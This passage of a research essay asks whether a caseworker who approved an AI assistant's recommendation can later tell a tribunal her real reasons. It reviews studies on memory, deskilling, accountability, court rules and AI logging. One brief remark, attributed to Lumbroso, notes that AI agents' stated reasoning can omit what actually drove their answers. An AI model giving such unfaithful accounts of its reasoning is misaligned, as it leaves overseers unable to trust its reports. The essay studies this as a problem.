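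Their exploratory analysis of the conversations does suggest that help can have a different effect after it ends. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. The researchers examined 21 such strategies, so some of these correlations will be due to chance. Anyone who has to question an overseer may learn more from one participant's remark in week 4. The chatbot had stressed the importance of checking several sources, but the participant said, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process".

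### Supervised mathematics tests

Laboratory experiments last minutes or weeks, while people use AI at work and at school for years. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to work with an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems gradually fell below what their time on graph problems would predict. By 2025 the difference had reached 27 per cent.

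The researchers then looked at a placement test that many universities use to assign students to mathematics courses. They used 6,698 answers to 66 randomly assigned questions, all from students who took the test under supervision and could not use AI. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2 to 44 per cent). A fall of that size would reduce a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students used AI.

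Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. But the fall and the rise could have different causes. Students who use AI during unsupervised tests would produce the rise, however they had studied. Something else that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading, could have caused the fall on supervised tests.

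The researchers could not observe whether any student had used AI. They also took the study times and the test results from different groups of students, so they could not show that the students who hurried were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. The data also do not show how long before the test a student had learned to solve a given type of problem, which makes the effect of delay hard to judge.

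### From new problems to one old decision

None of these studies asked people for the reasons behind an earlier decision and compared the answer with a record of their thinking. They mostly measured general skill, which affects how well the caseworker could work out the reasons for the refusal again from the file. If months of using the assistant have made her less skilled or less patient with sixty pages of evidence, she may find poorer reasons the night before the hearing, even if she clearly remembers what she thought of the doctor's letter.

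The repeated claims in Churina and colleagues' experiment come closer, since people returned to claims they had judged before. But Churina and colleagues did not ask anyone for reasons, so the loss of a verdict in ten days does not show that the reasons for it are lost by six weeks. The caseworker also does not have to remember her verdict, because it is in the refusal letter. Still, research on gist makes it likely that reasons fade sooner than verdicts, because a verdict sums up a case while the reasons depend on its details.

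The studies also suggest two ways AI could affect her account. The programming students who used ChatGPT knew less from the start and then forgot at about the same rate as everyone else. If people remember reasons the same way, a caseworker who relied on the assistant would already give a thinner account on the afternoon of the refusal, and the office could discover this by asking her then. People who used Althea did very well at first but then lost most of their advantage. A caseworker like them might give an excellent account that afternoon, while the assistant's argument was fresh in her mind, and a poor one six weeks later. In that case, questioning staff on the day would make the office too confident about what staff could later tell a tribunal.

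Losing the assistant also affects her differently from someone facing a new problem. The assistant could have solved a fraction problem or checked an unfamiliar claim for that person, but at the hearing its page would serve mainly as a reminder of the case, and possibly a misleading one.

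## What the person may consult when questioned

Anything the caseworker consults at the hearing, including the assistant's page, may remind her of her actual reasoning or give her reasons she never had, so nobody can interpret her account without knowing what she consulted.

| What she has at the hearing | What it can revive | What it lets her re-derive | What it may implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her memory alone | Whatever the question happens to bring back | Only what she would say about any such claim | Her usual reasons, or ideas contained in the question |
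| The case file | Thoughts she had while reading those documents | Most of the good reasons for refusing, or for paying | The importance of facts she missed on the day |
| The file and her own notes | The thinking around what she wrote down | The same reasons, starting from the ones she noted | A belief that the notes cover everything she considered |
| The file and the AI transcript | Thoughts she had while reading the assistant's page | The assistant's argument | The assistant's reasons, remembered as hers |
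| The file and a new assistant | Very little, except by luck | A polished case for the refusal | Reasons that nobody had at the time |

She will probably say least when she has no papers, but what she says is easier to interpret. If she mentions that the doctor's letter was two years old, she cannot have just read that in the file. An experimenter can keep the papers from her, but a tribunal usually can't, because she will have prepared from the file the night before. Even without papers, she may rationalise from how she normally treats old letters.

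### Why the file may be a poor reminder

A 1973 experiment by the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson gives some reason to doubt that the doctor's letter is the best reminder of what she thought of it. People studied words printed beside weakly related ones, such as "WATER" beside "whisky". Later they saw strongly related words, such as "lake", and wrote down whatever came to mind, often a studied word such as "water". When asked which of the words they had written came from the list, they identified only 24 per cent of the studied ones. When they saw the weakly related words again, such as "whisky", they recalled 63 per cent of the studied words, including some they had failed to recognise in their own handwriting.

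Tulving and Thomson explained this result with a principle they called encoding specificity, which holds that a cue helps people remember something to the extent that it matches how they originally took it in. In the 1970 paper that led up to this experiment, Thomson and Tulving describe a reviewer who strongly objected to the idea because it implies that even a lifelong association between two words can be useless as a reminder.

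The caseworker first met the doctor's evidence as half a sentence on the assistant's page. If she weighed it there, that half-sentence may be the cue she needs, as "whisky" was for Tulving and Thomson's participants, and the letter in the file may help her as little as "water" helped them. She could then lose the one cue that would have worked when the assistant is removed. A letter is a far richer reminder than a single word, so the effect may be much weaker for real documents. But the letter could also suffer from cue overload. Langston's *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 7*, a set of university lecture notes, describes this as a cue becoming linked to so many things that it stops bringing back any of them. After six weeks of claims that nearly all contained a doctor's letter, a question about "the doctor's letter" could call up dozens of them.

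People also remember best when a test calls for the same kind of thinking they did while learning, which psychologists call transfer-appropriate processing. In 1977, Morris, Bransford and Franks had people judge either what words meant or what they rhymed with. Those who had thought about meaning did better on an ordinary recognition test, but those who had thought about rhymes did better on a test about rhymes. Matuschak, in *Transfer-appropriate processing*, calls the second result counter-intuitive because attention to rhyme is usually a shallow way to learn. Depth still matters, however. Fisher and Craik found that people who studied meaning and received cues about meaning recalled more than people who studied rhymes and received cues about rhymes.

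On the morning of the refusal, the caseworker checked whether the assistant's page agreed with the physiotherapist's note. She could probably answer well if the tribunal asked whether the page had misquoted the note. But the tribunal instead asks her to compare the note with the letter, which she may not have done that day.

### Notes, transcripts and a new assistant

Suppose she had written on the day, "Dr's letter 2 yrs old. Physio saw him last month, prefer physio." Rereading this might bring back the whole episode, including details the note leaves out, such as that she had thought of ringing the doctor and decided against it. If she remembers nothing, she can only read the note aloud. American evidence law treats these two situations differently. A witness may look at a document to refresh her memory and then testify from memory. If that fails, Rule 803(5) of the Federal Rules of Evidence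 lets a lawyer read the document to the court, provided the witness made or adopted it while the matter was fresh in her mind and it accurately reflects what she knew. The court learns her reason in both cases, but it hears testimony from her memory only in the first.

A transcript of her exchange with the AI can correct her claim, "I noticed that the letter was two years old", by showing that the assistant mentioned the date first. It may also be closer than the file to how she took in the case. But it contains every reason the assistant gave, in fluent prose that she could easily adopt as her own. Her own messages are more useful. If she typed, "Is the doctor's letter still current?", she had evidently thought about its age before the assistant replied. A tribunal with the transcript should therefore pay most attention to what she typed, and an office that saves only the assistant's output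 loses the more informative part of the exchange.

If the office gave her its new assistant, she would have an AI to consult again, but not the old one. The new assistant took no part in the decision, so if she asks it why the claim was refused, it can only compose reasons from the file. She may read them and sincerely think, "Yes, that was it." The office also can't reliably recreate the lost page by asking again. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a position paper about delegating work to AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) points out that nobody can replay an original session, and that a different model given the same brief reveals only its own basis for deciding.

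### How the tribunal asks

A specific question, such as "Did the age of the letter matter?", can prompt a memory but also suggest an answer. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and used the word "hit" with others. A week later, 32 per cent of the "smashed" group and 14 per cent of the "hit" group said they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

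A tribunal can limit the damage by asking the caseworker for an open account first and leaving its specific questions until she has finished. Police interviewers use a more developed method called the cognitive interview, which Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman devised in the 1980s, based partly on encoding specificity. The interviewer asks witnesses to picture the original surroundings, then lets them report everything that comes to mind without interruption. The caseworker could start by recalling where she was sitting and which claim she had handled just before. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Memon, Meissner and Fraser found that the method produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews, with a small increase in errors. Those witnesses were reporting events, though, and it is uncertain whether the method works as well for reasons, which have no colour or location to picture.

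Time limits probably have the opposite effect. Searching for one particular claim takes longer than stating a general rule about old letters, so if she has to answer at once, she is likely to give the rule first.

The examiner's attitude is harder to study. The nearest evidence concerns the audience people expect, not how an examiner treats them. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four controversial policies, including capital punishment. Most expected to justify their views afterwards to another participant, and some of these knew whether that person was liberal or conservative. People wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position on a rating scale. Coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, based on how well people recognised different sides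 of an issue and worked out how they were connected.

| Whom people expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity, thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People in the experiment thought most carefully when they had not yet taken a position and expected an audience whose views they did not know. If they had already taken a position, expecting to justify it made their thinking simpler, whoever the audience was. The differences were modest on a seven-point scale, and none of the participants had made a decision that affected anyone else. Still, the caseworker took her position six weeks ago, so she will probably tend to defend it even in front of a courteous examiner. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led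 the experiment, told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps people think critically only if they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done, a condition that appeal hearings seem unlikely to meet.

### Learning in advance that someone will ask

Everyone in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment who had to justify their views knew this from the start, so the experiment tested the effect of having taken a position, not of advance notice. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on both in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must justify themselves to an audience that cares how they reached their decision and whose views they do not know. People who learn this afterwards tend to look for arguments for what they have already decided.

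Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, tested the effect of telling people in advance that they would have to justify their judgments. Participants read a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality test and predicted the answers to 16 more. Some learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned this only after reading them, and some never had to justify anything. Those who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy than either other group.

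An experiment Tetlock published in 1983 comes closer to testing memory for a case. People judged the evidence in a murder case, and those who expected to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence and gave less undue weight to what they had read first. The experiment tested memory for evidence soon after reading it, which is quite different from remembering one's reasons after six weeks. It does suggest that people can take in evidence better when they know beforehand that they will have to justify their decision. But the caseworker receives the notice of appeal long after reading the letter, too late for it to make her read more carefully.

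An office also should not expect too much from warning its staff that someone may question them. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with professionals from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes a study in which auditors and salespeople both distorted information in favour of whichever option was ahead. Accountability reduced this only among the salespeople, and only slightly. A caseworker who knows that her manager dislikes successful appeals may likewise record the reasons her manager will accept, even if they are not the most accurate ones.

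### Having to write a reason

An office could go further and require a written reason for each decision. *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) found that students rated people's performance more accurately when they had to justify the ratings in writing, although a hint about earlier ratings also swayed them.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the same requirement on advice from an AI. Students on a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four sound and four flawed, as the researchers had instructed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept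 or reject each suggestion separately, and 64 of them also had to write a brief reason each time.

Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, while those who only clicked accepted 65 per cent. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86 per cent against 81, though that difference was not statistically significant. So the requirement made them more discriminating without making them suspicious of suggestions in general. Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of the extra time and the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. In addition, half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than a current model would normally produce.

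The experiment did not test whether students later remembered the reasons they wrote. Research on generating and retrieving material gives some grounds to expect that they would, at least for reasons they worked out themselves. But many students evidently did not work out their own. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some students repeated the AI's claims about a suggestion's benefits, and some pasted the same few words under several suggestions. If a student found "worth adding" in her notes six weeks later, she could tell that she had agreed with the suggestion but not why.

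When explaining why they rejected the suggestion with the bogus theory, 24 students wrote that the theory was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that something was factually wrong. If those 18 had to explain the rejection later with the suggestion in front of them, several might well look up the theory, discover that it did not exist and give that as their reason. That would be a better reason than their original one, but without the note they wrote at the time, nobody could tell that they had only found it afterward.

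### Would good records make memory unnecessary?

When a caseworker's two-line note from the day of a decision conflicts with her memory six weeks later, the tribunal should normally believe the note. An office that recorded each decision properly could answer any tribunal from its files. But the records offices keep, or are likely to keep, often don't contain the caseworker's reasoning, so what she remembers still matters.

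Article 12 of the AI Act will require providers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Omnibus postponed these articles along with Article 14, and they will apply from the same dates.

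For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It has no such list for benefits systems, and it does not require anyone to log why a person agreed with the output of either kind of system. A detailed log might show that a caseworker had the doctor's letter open for eight seconds before she approved a refusal. That would be valuable evidence that she hardly read it, but a log showing the letter open for forty minutes would not show what she made of it. An office that keeps logs for only the minimum period may also delete them before a slow appeal is heard.

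Lumbroso uses felony sentencing in Virginia to show what can happen when nobody has to record reasons. For some low-risk defendants, judges there saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison. They had to explain in writing any sentence outside the official guidelines, but they could follow or ignore the recommendation and still be within them. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that, among defendants with the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants. The pattern appeared only in statistics covering many cases, because no judge had to record the reasons for a particular choice. Lumbroso accepts that a duty to give reasons might not have narrowed the gap, since people can use reasons to make a decision look justified as easily as to constrain it.

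When a form has a box for reasons, caseworkers may also be tempted to let the assistant fill it in. Suppose the assistant drafts the line "Officer considered GP letter but gave greater weight to recent physiotherapy evidence", and the caseworker clicks to approve it. The file now contains a dated, specific and sensible reason, but no evidence that she considered the letter. At the hearing this is worse than an empty box, because she will read the line as her own note and may come to remember doing what it describes. The office could reduce the risk by recording whether she or the assistant drafted each reason and keeping any changes she made.

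Lumbroso writes that "a retrievable statement of reasoning is not retrievable reasoning". He is discussing AI agents, whose stated reasoning can leave out what drove their answers, but the point applies equally to people. He argues that if an office never checks the reasons in its records, the form only adds boxes to fill in before an approval that nobody scrutinizes.

His remedy is to record the condition under which the decision would have gone the other way. The caseworker might write, "Would have paid if the doctor's letter were from this year." With an AI agent, a researcher can test such a statement by changing that one fact and running the same model again to see whether its choice changes. Nobody can rerun the caseworker's decision, but a colleague could at least compare her condition with how she decided similar claims. Lumbroso has not yet run his test on real records, and his own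 experience suggests that people find the condition hard to write. When he audited ten such entries from his own projects, all ten stated how difficult or expensive it would be to reverse the decision, but none stated what would justify reversing it.

Even a truthful note cannot cover every question that someone might later ask. The tribunal would learn from the caseworker's two lines why she preferred the physiotherapist, but not whether she had noticed that his note described a walk of only fifty metres. Her memory is the only source for anything she left out.

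### What courts do with late reasons

Judges were dealing with reasons given after a decision long before AI, and they have mostly avoided relying on anyone's memory. The American and English cases below concern courts that review whether an official decided lawfully. A tribunal that decides a benefits claim afresh needs the official's reasons less.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order about shares that managers had bought in their company during its reorganisation. The Commission had based the order on principles from earlier court decisions. The Court held that those decisions did not support the order. It refused to consider whether the Commission's practical experience might have justified the order, because the Commission had not relied on that experience at the time. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds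 the agency gave when it made the order. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. An agency may therefore justify the same result with new reasons, as long as it does so openly and takes responsibility for a new decision.

Under *Chenery*, the official's memory is irrelevant, but the rule works well only if the recorded reasons were the official's own. If the assistant drafts a refusal letter and the caseworker signs it unread, a court applying the rule will examine the assistant's reasons as though they were the office's.

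*United States v. Morgan* (1941) makes it difficult to find out how an official reached a decision. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for firms that traded livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. At the trial, the firms' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a memorandum in their favour. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer such questions, just as a judge does not have to testify about how she reached a judgment. The Court presumed that officials do their work conscientiously. That presumption is easier to accept for a Secretary with a long record and a written order than for someone who approves fifty AI recommendations in an afternoon.

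The Court allowed for exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute about a motorway through a park in Memphis. Courts may question officials about their thinking if they made no formal findings at the time, because that may be the only way to review the decision. If the officials did make findings, a challenger must first show strong evidence of bad faith. American courts therefore turn to an official's memory mainly when the record is missing and they have the least evidence to check that memory against.

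Judges face similar demands. Lumbroso cites *Curtis v. Finneran* (1980), in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how he arrived at the sum he awarded. The state's rules require a judge who sits without a jury to set out findings and conclusions, and the court held that conclusions alone were not enough.

English courts let officials add to their reasons, within limits. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a housing officer had refused help to a homeless man who said he had left his home in Greece because of harassment. When the man challenged the decision, the officer gave a sworn statement with different reasons from those in the refusal letter. The Court of Appeal did not let the council rely on the new reasons. Where the law requires an authority to give reasons with its decision, later evidence may clarify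 them, for instance by correcting a slip or an unclear phrase, but should not normally change their substance. In a 2001 case against Chelsea College of Art and Design, the High Court added that a judge should consider how late the new reasons are and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to support the decision.

Under these rules, courts rely a little more on memory than American courts do, on the assumption that an official can still say what she meant. But a judge who tests late reasons chiefly by whether they fit the original letter will sometimes get the wrong result. The judge may reject a reason the official remembers accurately because it contradicts her letter, and is more likely to accept an invented reason that fits. If the caseworker's refusal letter said only that recent medical evidence did not support the claim, her answer about the age of the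 doctor's letter would fit the refusal whether or not she remembered that being her reason.

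## Practitioners who already had the skill

Most people in the AI studies so far were students or online participants, and many were attempting something new. Shen and Tamkin's developers, for example, were learning an unfamiliar library, so their low quiz scores reflect a skill they hadn't acquired. If the caseworker had decided disability claims for fifteen years before the office bought its assistant, she would already have the skill, and the risk would be losing it.

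Losing a skill and failing to develop it are easy to confuse, because both lead to poor results once the assistant is gone. Trattner (2026) warns in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that people who do worse than others who practised unaided have not necessarily become worse than they were. To show a loss, a researcher needs comparable measurements from before and after. Even these measure general skill, while the tribunal is asking about one claim.

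### How experience changes memory for a case

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed how much knowledge helps people take in a situation. They let three chess players look at positions from real games for five seconds. The master could then put about sixteen of some two dozen pieces back in place, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. He did better on real positions because he saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw single ones, not because his memory was better in general.

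An experienced caseworker can probably take in a medical file in a similar way. A trainee would have to remember two documents and a handful of facts about each, but the caseworker has less to remember because she recognizes a familiar kind of conflict between an old opinion and a recent observation. If she forgets it anyway, her knowledge makes the reasons easier to work out again. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh readers who are as experienced as she is. If they were students, a researcher might mistake the effect of her training for memory of the case.

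But experts do not always remember more of a case. In research published in 1993, Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen asked people at different stages of a medical career to read a patient's case and write down what they remembered. Advanced students recalled more than experienced doctors, although experienced doctors are generally better at diagnosis. Schmidt and Boshuizen's explanation was that experienced doctors combine many findings into one concept, such as sepsis, and remember the concept instead of the findings. The caseworker might likewise remember "GP evidence out of date" and forget that the letter said the claimant could not stand for more than ten minutes.

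Familiarity also makes it harder to know what happened on a particular occasion. Around 1980, Arthur Graesser and colleagues tested people's memory for stories about routine events, such as a meal in a restaurant. People could tell which unusual actions had been in a story, but they could barely distinguish typical actions that had been in it from typical ones that hadn't. Checking the date of a doctor's letter is just as routine for the caseworker, so she may be sure she did it for this claim because she does it for nearly all of them. She would be more likely to remember something odd, such as a letter written on the back of a prescription form.

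An expert who rationalises a past decision is therefore likely to give her standard rationale. It will be sensible and often correct, because she usually follows it, but it will be wrong about the claims in which she departed from her usual practice. An appeal may well concern one of those.

### Professionals' memory of their own work

The Watergate scandal led to a famous comparison of a professional's memory with a record made at the time. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified to the US Senate about dozens of meetings, which he had recalled with the help of newspaper cuttings. Nobody on the committee knew then that Nixon had recorded his conversations. In 1981, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with transcripts of the recordings.

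Dean's account of a meeting nine months before he testified was detailed and almost entirely wrong about what people had said. He remembered the gist of a meeting three months before his testimony much better, at least the part where he delivered a prepared report. Neisser noted that Dean was right about the larger matter, that Nixon knew of the cover-up. Neisser thought that what Dean seemed to remember from single conversations drew on what had been true of many. A caseworker who has weighed hundreds of old letters could make the same kind of mistake. However, Dean is only one person, and he was recalling conversations, not his reasons for a decision.

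Professionals also misremember their own judgements. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking political experts to recall the probabilities they had given to various events. They tended to remember giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had. This is the hindsight effect that Fischhoff found, but in specialists.

In a 1989 experiment by the accounting researchers Moeckel and Plumlee, auditors read the papers of an audit and later judged whether they recognised statements from them. They were often as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The audit was an exercise rather than one of their own past engagements, but the result still gives a tribunal little reason to trust a professional's certainty about what was in a file.

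Rereading the file might not lead an expert back to her original judgement either. In 2007, Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported on seven experienced software professionals who had estimated how much work sixty tasks would take. Over three months, they estimated six of the tasks twice, and their two estimates for the same task differed by an average of 71 per cent. Estimating effort is very uncertain, and a caseworker who applies written rules should be more consistent. But an expert who works through a case again may still reason differently from the first time, even if her reasoning is competent both times.

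These studies test memory for conversations, forecasts and evidence, so they come closer to measuring case memory than any test of general skill does. They don't test memory for how someone weighed one piece of evidence against another, which is what the tribunal is asking about.

### Pilots and the skills that fade

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

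Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the experiment can't show how much cognitive or manual skill they had lost. Researchers often cite it as evidence that automation erodes cognitive skills faster than manual ones, and Trattner summarises it as showing that rarely practised flying skills degrade, especially cognitive ones. This reading is plausible, since licensed pilots must once have been able to do all these things. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, goes further and derives a monthly rate of forgetting for aviation from a related finding, that 38 per cent of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. It attributes the slow rate to the durability of motor skills, although situational awareness is a cognitive skill.

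The caseworker's skill is almost entirely the kind of thinking the pilots had trouble with. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight may have been practising all along. If the same is true in a benefits office, a caseworker who keeps thinking about the claims could retain her skill while using an assistant. But the study tested general skill in a simulator and did not ask the pilots to explain decisions from earlier flights.

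### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI affects experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

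In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the system.

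Before the endoscopists started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

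The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have searched less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen by chance if those centres had had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient did not change.

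Even if AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. An endoscopist who expects a box to appear around each growth may search less thoroughly when no boxes appear. She could correct that as soon as she noticed it, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain. The study therefore suggests that experienced professionals came to perform worse without AI, but it can't show how far their general skill declined.

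*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the finding in a letter to the journal under the same title. In June 2026, a Norwegian trial reported a different result.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not depend on laboratory results. The Norwegian figures in the table's last column come from after the AI had gone, while the Polish figure comes from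 days without AI when endoscopists were still using it on other days.

| Endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians did about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been an effect that disappears after AI is removed. This would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill.

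There are other ways to reconcile the two results. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show any decline in finding them. The estimate is also imprecise, because there were only six experienced endoscopists, of whom three improved and three got worse. Its confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

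The less experienced endoscopists found significantly more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was also higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who did each examination. The three endoscopists with the lowest rates at the start did very few of the later examinations. All seven were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

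Finding a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, very different from weighing a letter against a note. Nobody in either country asked endoscopists why they had dismissed a particular fold of tissue weeks earlier, so neither study provides evidence about how well they remember individual cases.

### Consultants outside their field

Professionals can also use AI for work they were never trained to do. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, a 2024 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. A randomly chosen half received GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The rest learned to use ordinary sources such as Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then did two of three data science tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. One task was to clean two datasets in Python, another tested statistical understanding,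 and another was to predict football results.

Among the 487 consultants analyzed, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. The researchers had designed the tasks so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone. Everyone then answered five technical questions without GPT-4, including one about which methods can deal with missing data, and the two groups did equally well.

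The consultants who used GPT-4 did much better work but gained no measurable advantage in knowledge. More than 60 per cent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, so the result is not evidence that they lost knowledge they already had. Nor is it evidence that they learned less than the others, as Shen and Tamkin's developers did. The questions were also few and general, and one asked only for the chance of getting three heads in a row. Consultants answered them right after the tasks and did not have to explain their own code. The experiment therefore tested whether they had acquired general skill and did not test their memory of specific cases.

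Forty-four of the firm's data scientists, who already had the skill, completed the tasks without AI to provide a standard for the consultants' work. If some of them had used GPT-4 for several months and then worked without it, Wiles and colleagues could have learned something about skill loss. The consultants were experienced professionals, but they were beginners at the work the experiment tested. An experienced caseworker would be in the same position if her office moved her to housing claims and gave her an assistant that knew the housing rules.

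### How far the other findings carry over

Education is a poor substitute for years of doing a particular job, so comparing more and less educated people is a weak way to guess how experts would fare. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, earlier use of AI did not seem to harm anyone's unaided answers, but the less educated participants still scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated ones.

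Of the earlier findings, those about learning a new skill apply least to the caseworker, because the caseworker learned to weigh medical evidence without AI. A trainee who has never worked without the assistant is much more like the students in those studies. In a few years, many of the office's experienced staff may have learned the job with the assistant, and the Polish and Norwegian results for endoscopists with long careers will hardly apply to them.

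Findings about what people take in are more likely to apply to experts. In Zhi and colleagues' study, participants given 30 minutes remembered less of the evidence if they had a chatbot throughout. An expert might have recalled more of whatever she read. But if she reads only the assistant's half-sentence about the letter, she will not know what the rest of the letter said, even with fifteen years of experience.

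The effect of expertise on source memory is harder to predict. An expert is more likely to spot a poor argument from the assistant, and she may remember that she disagreed with it. But when the assistant gives the reason she would have given anyway, nothing about it marks it as the assistant's, so she could be more likely than a novice to remember it as her own. Zindulka and colleagues' tasks did not require professional knowledge, so their results can't settle this.

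### Fully skilled and unable to say why

If the office gave the caseworker twenty new claims to judge without the AI assistant in the week of the hearing, and she judged them as well as she did before the office bought it, the test would show no loss of general skill.

She has also decided about 240 claims since this refusal, at forty a week. When the tribunal asks why the physiotherapist's note counted for more than the doctor's letter, she explains that a recent observation is usually more informative than an old opinion, and that a therapist sees how a claimant moves. She does weigh such evidence this way, and any colleague would agree with it. But on the morning of the refusal, she was behind with her work and approved the recommendation after checking only the note.

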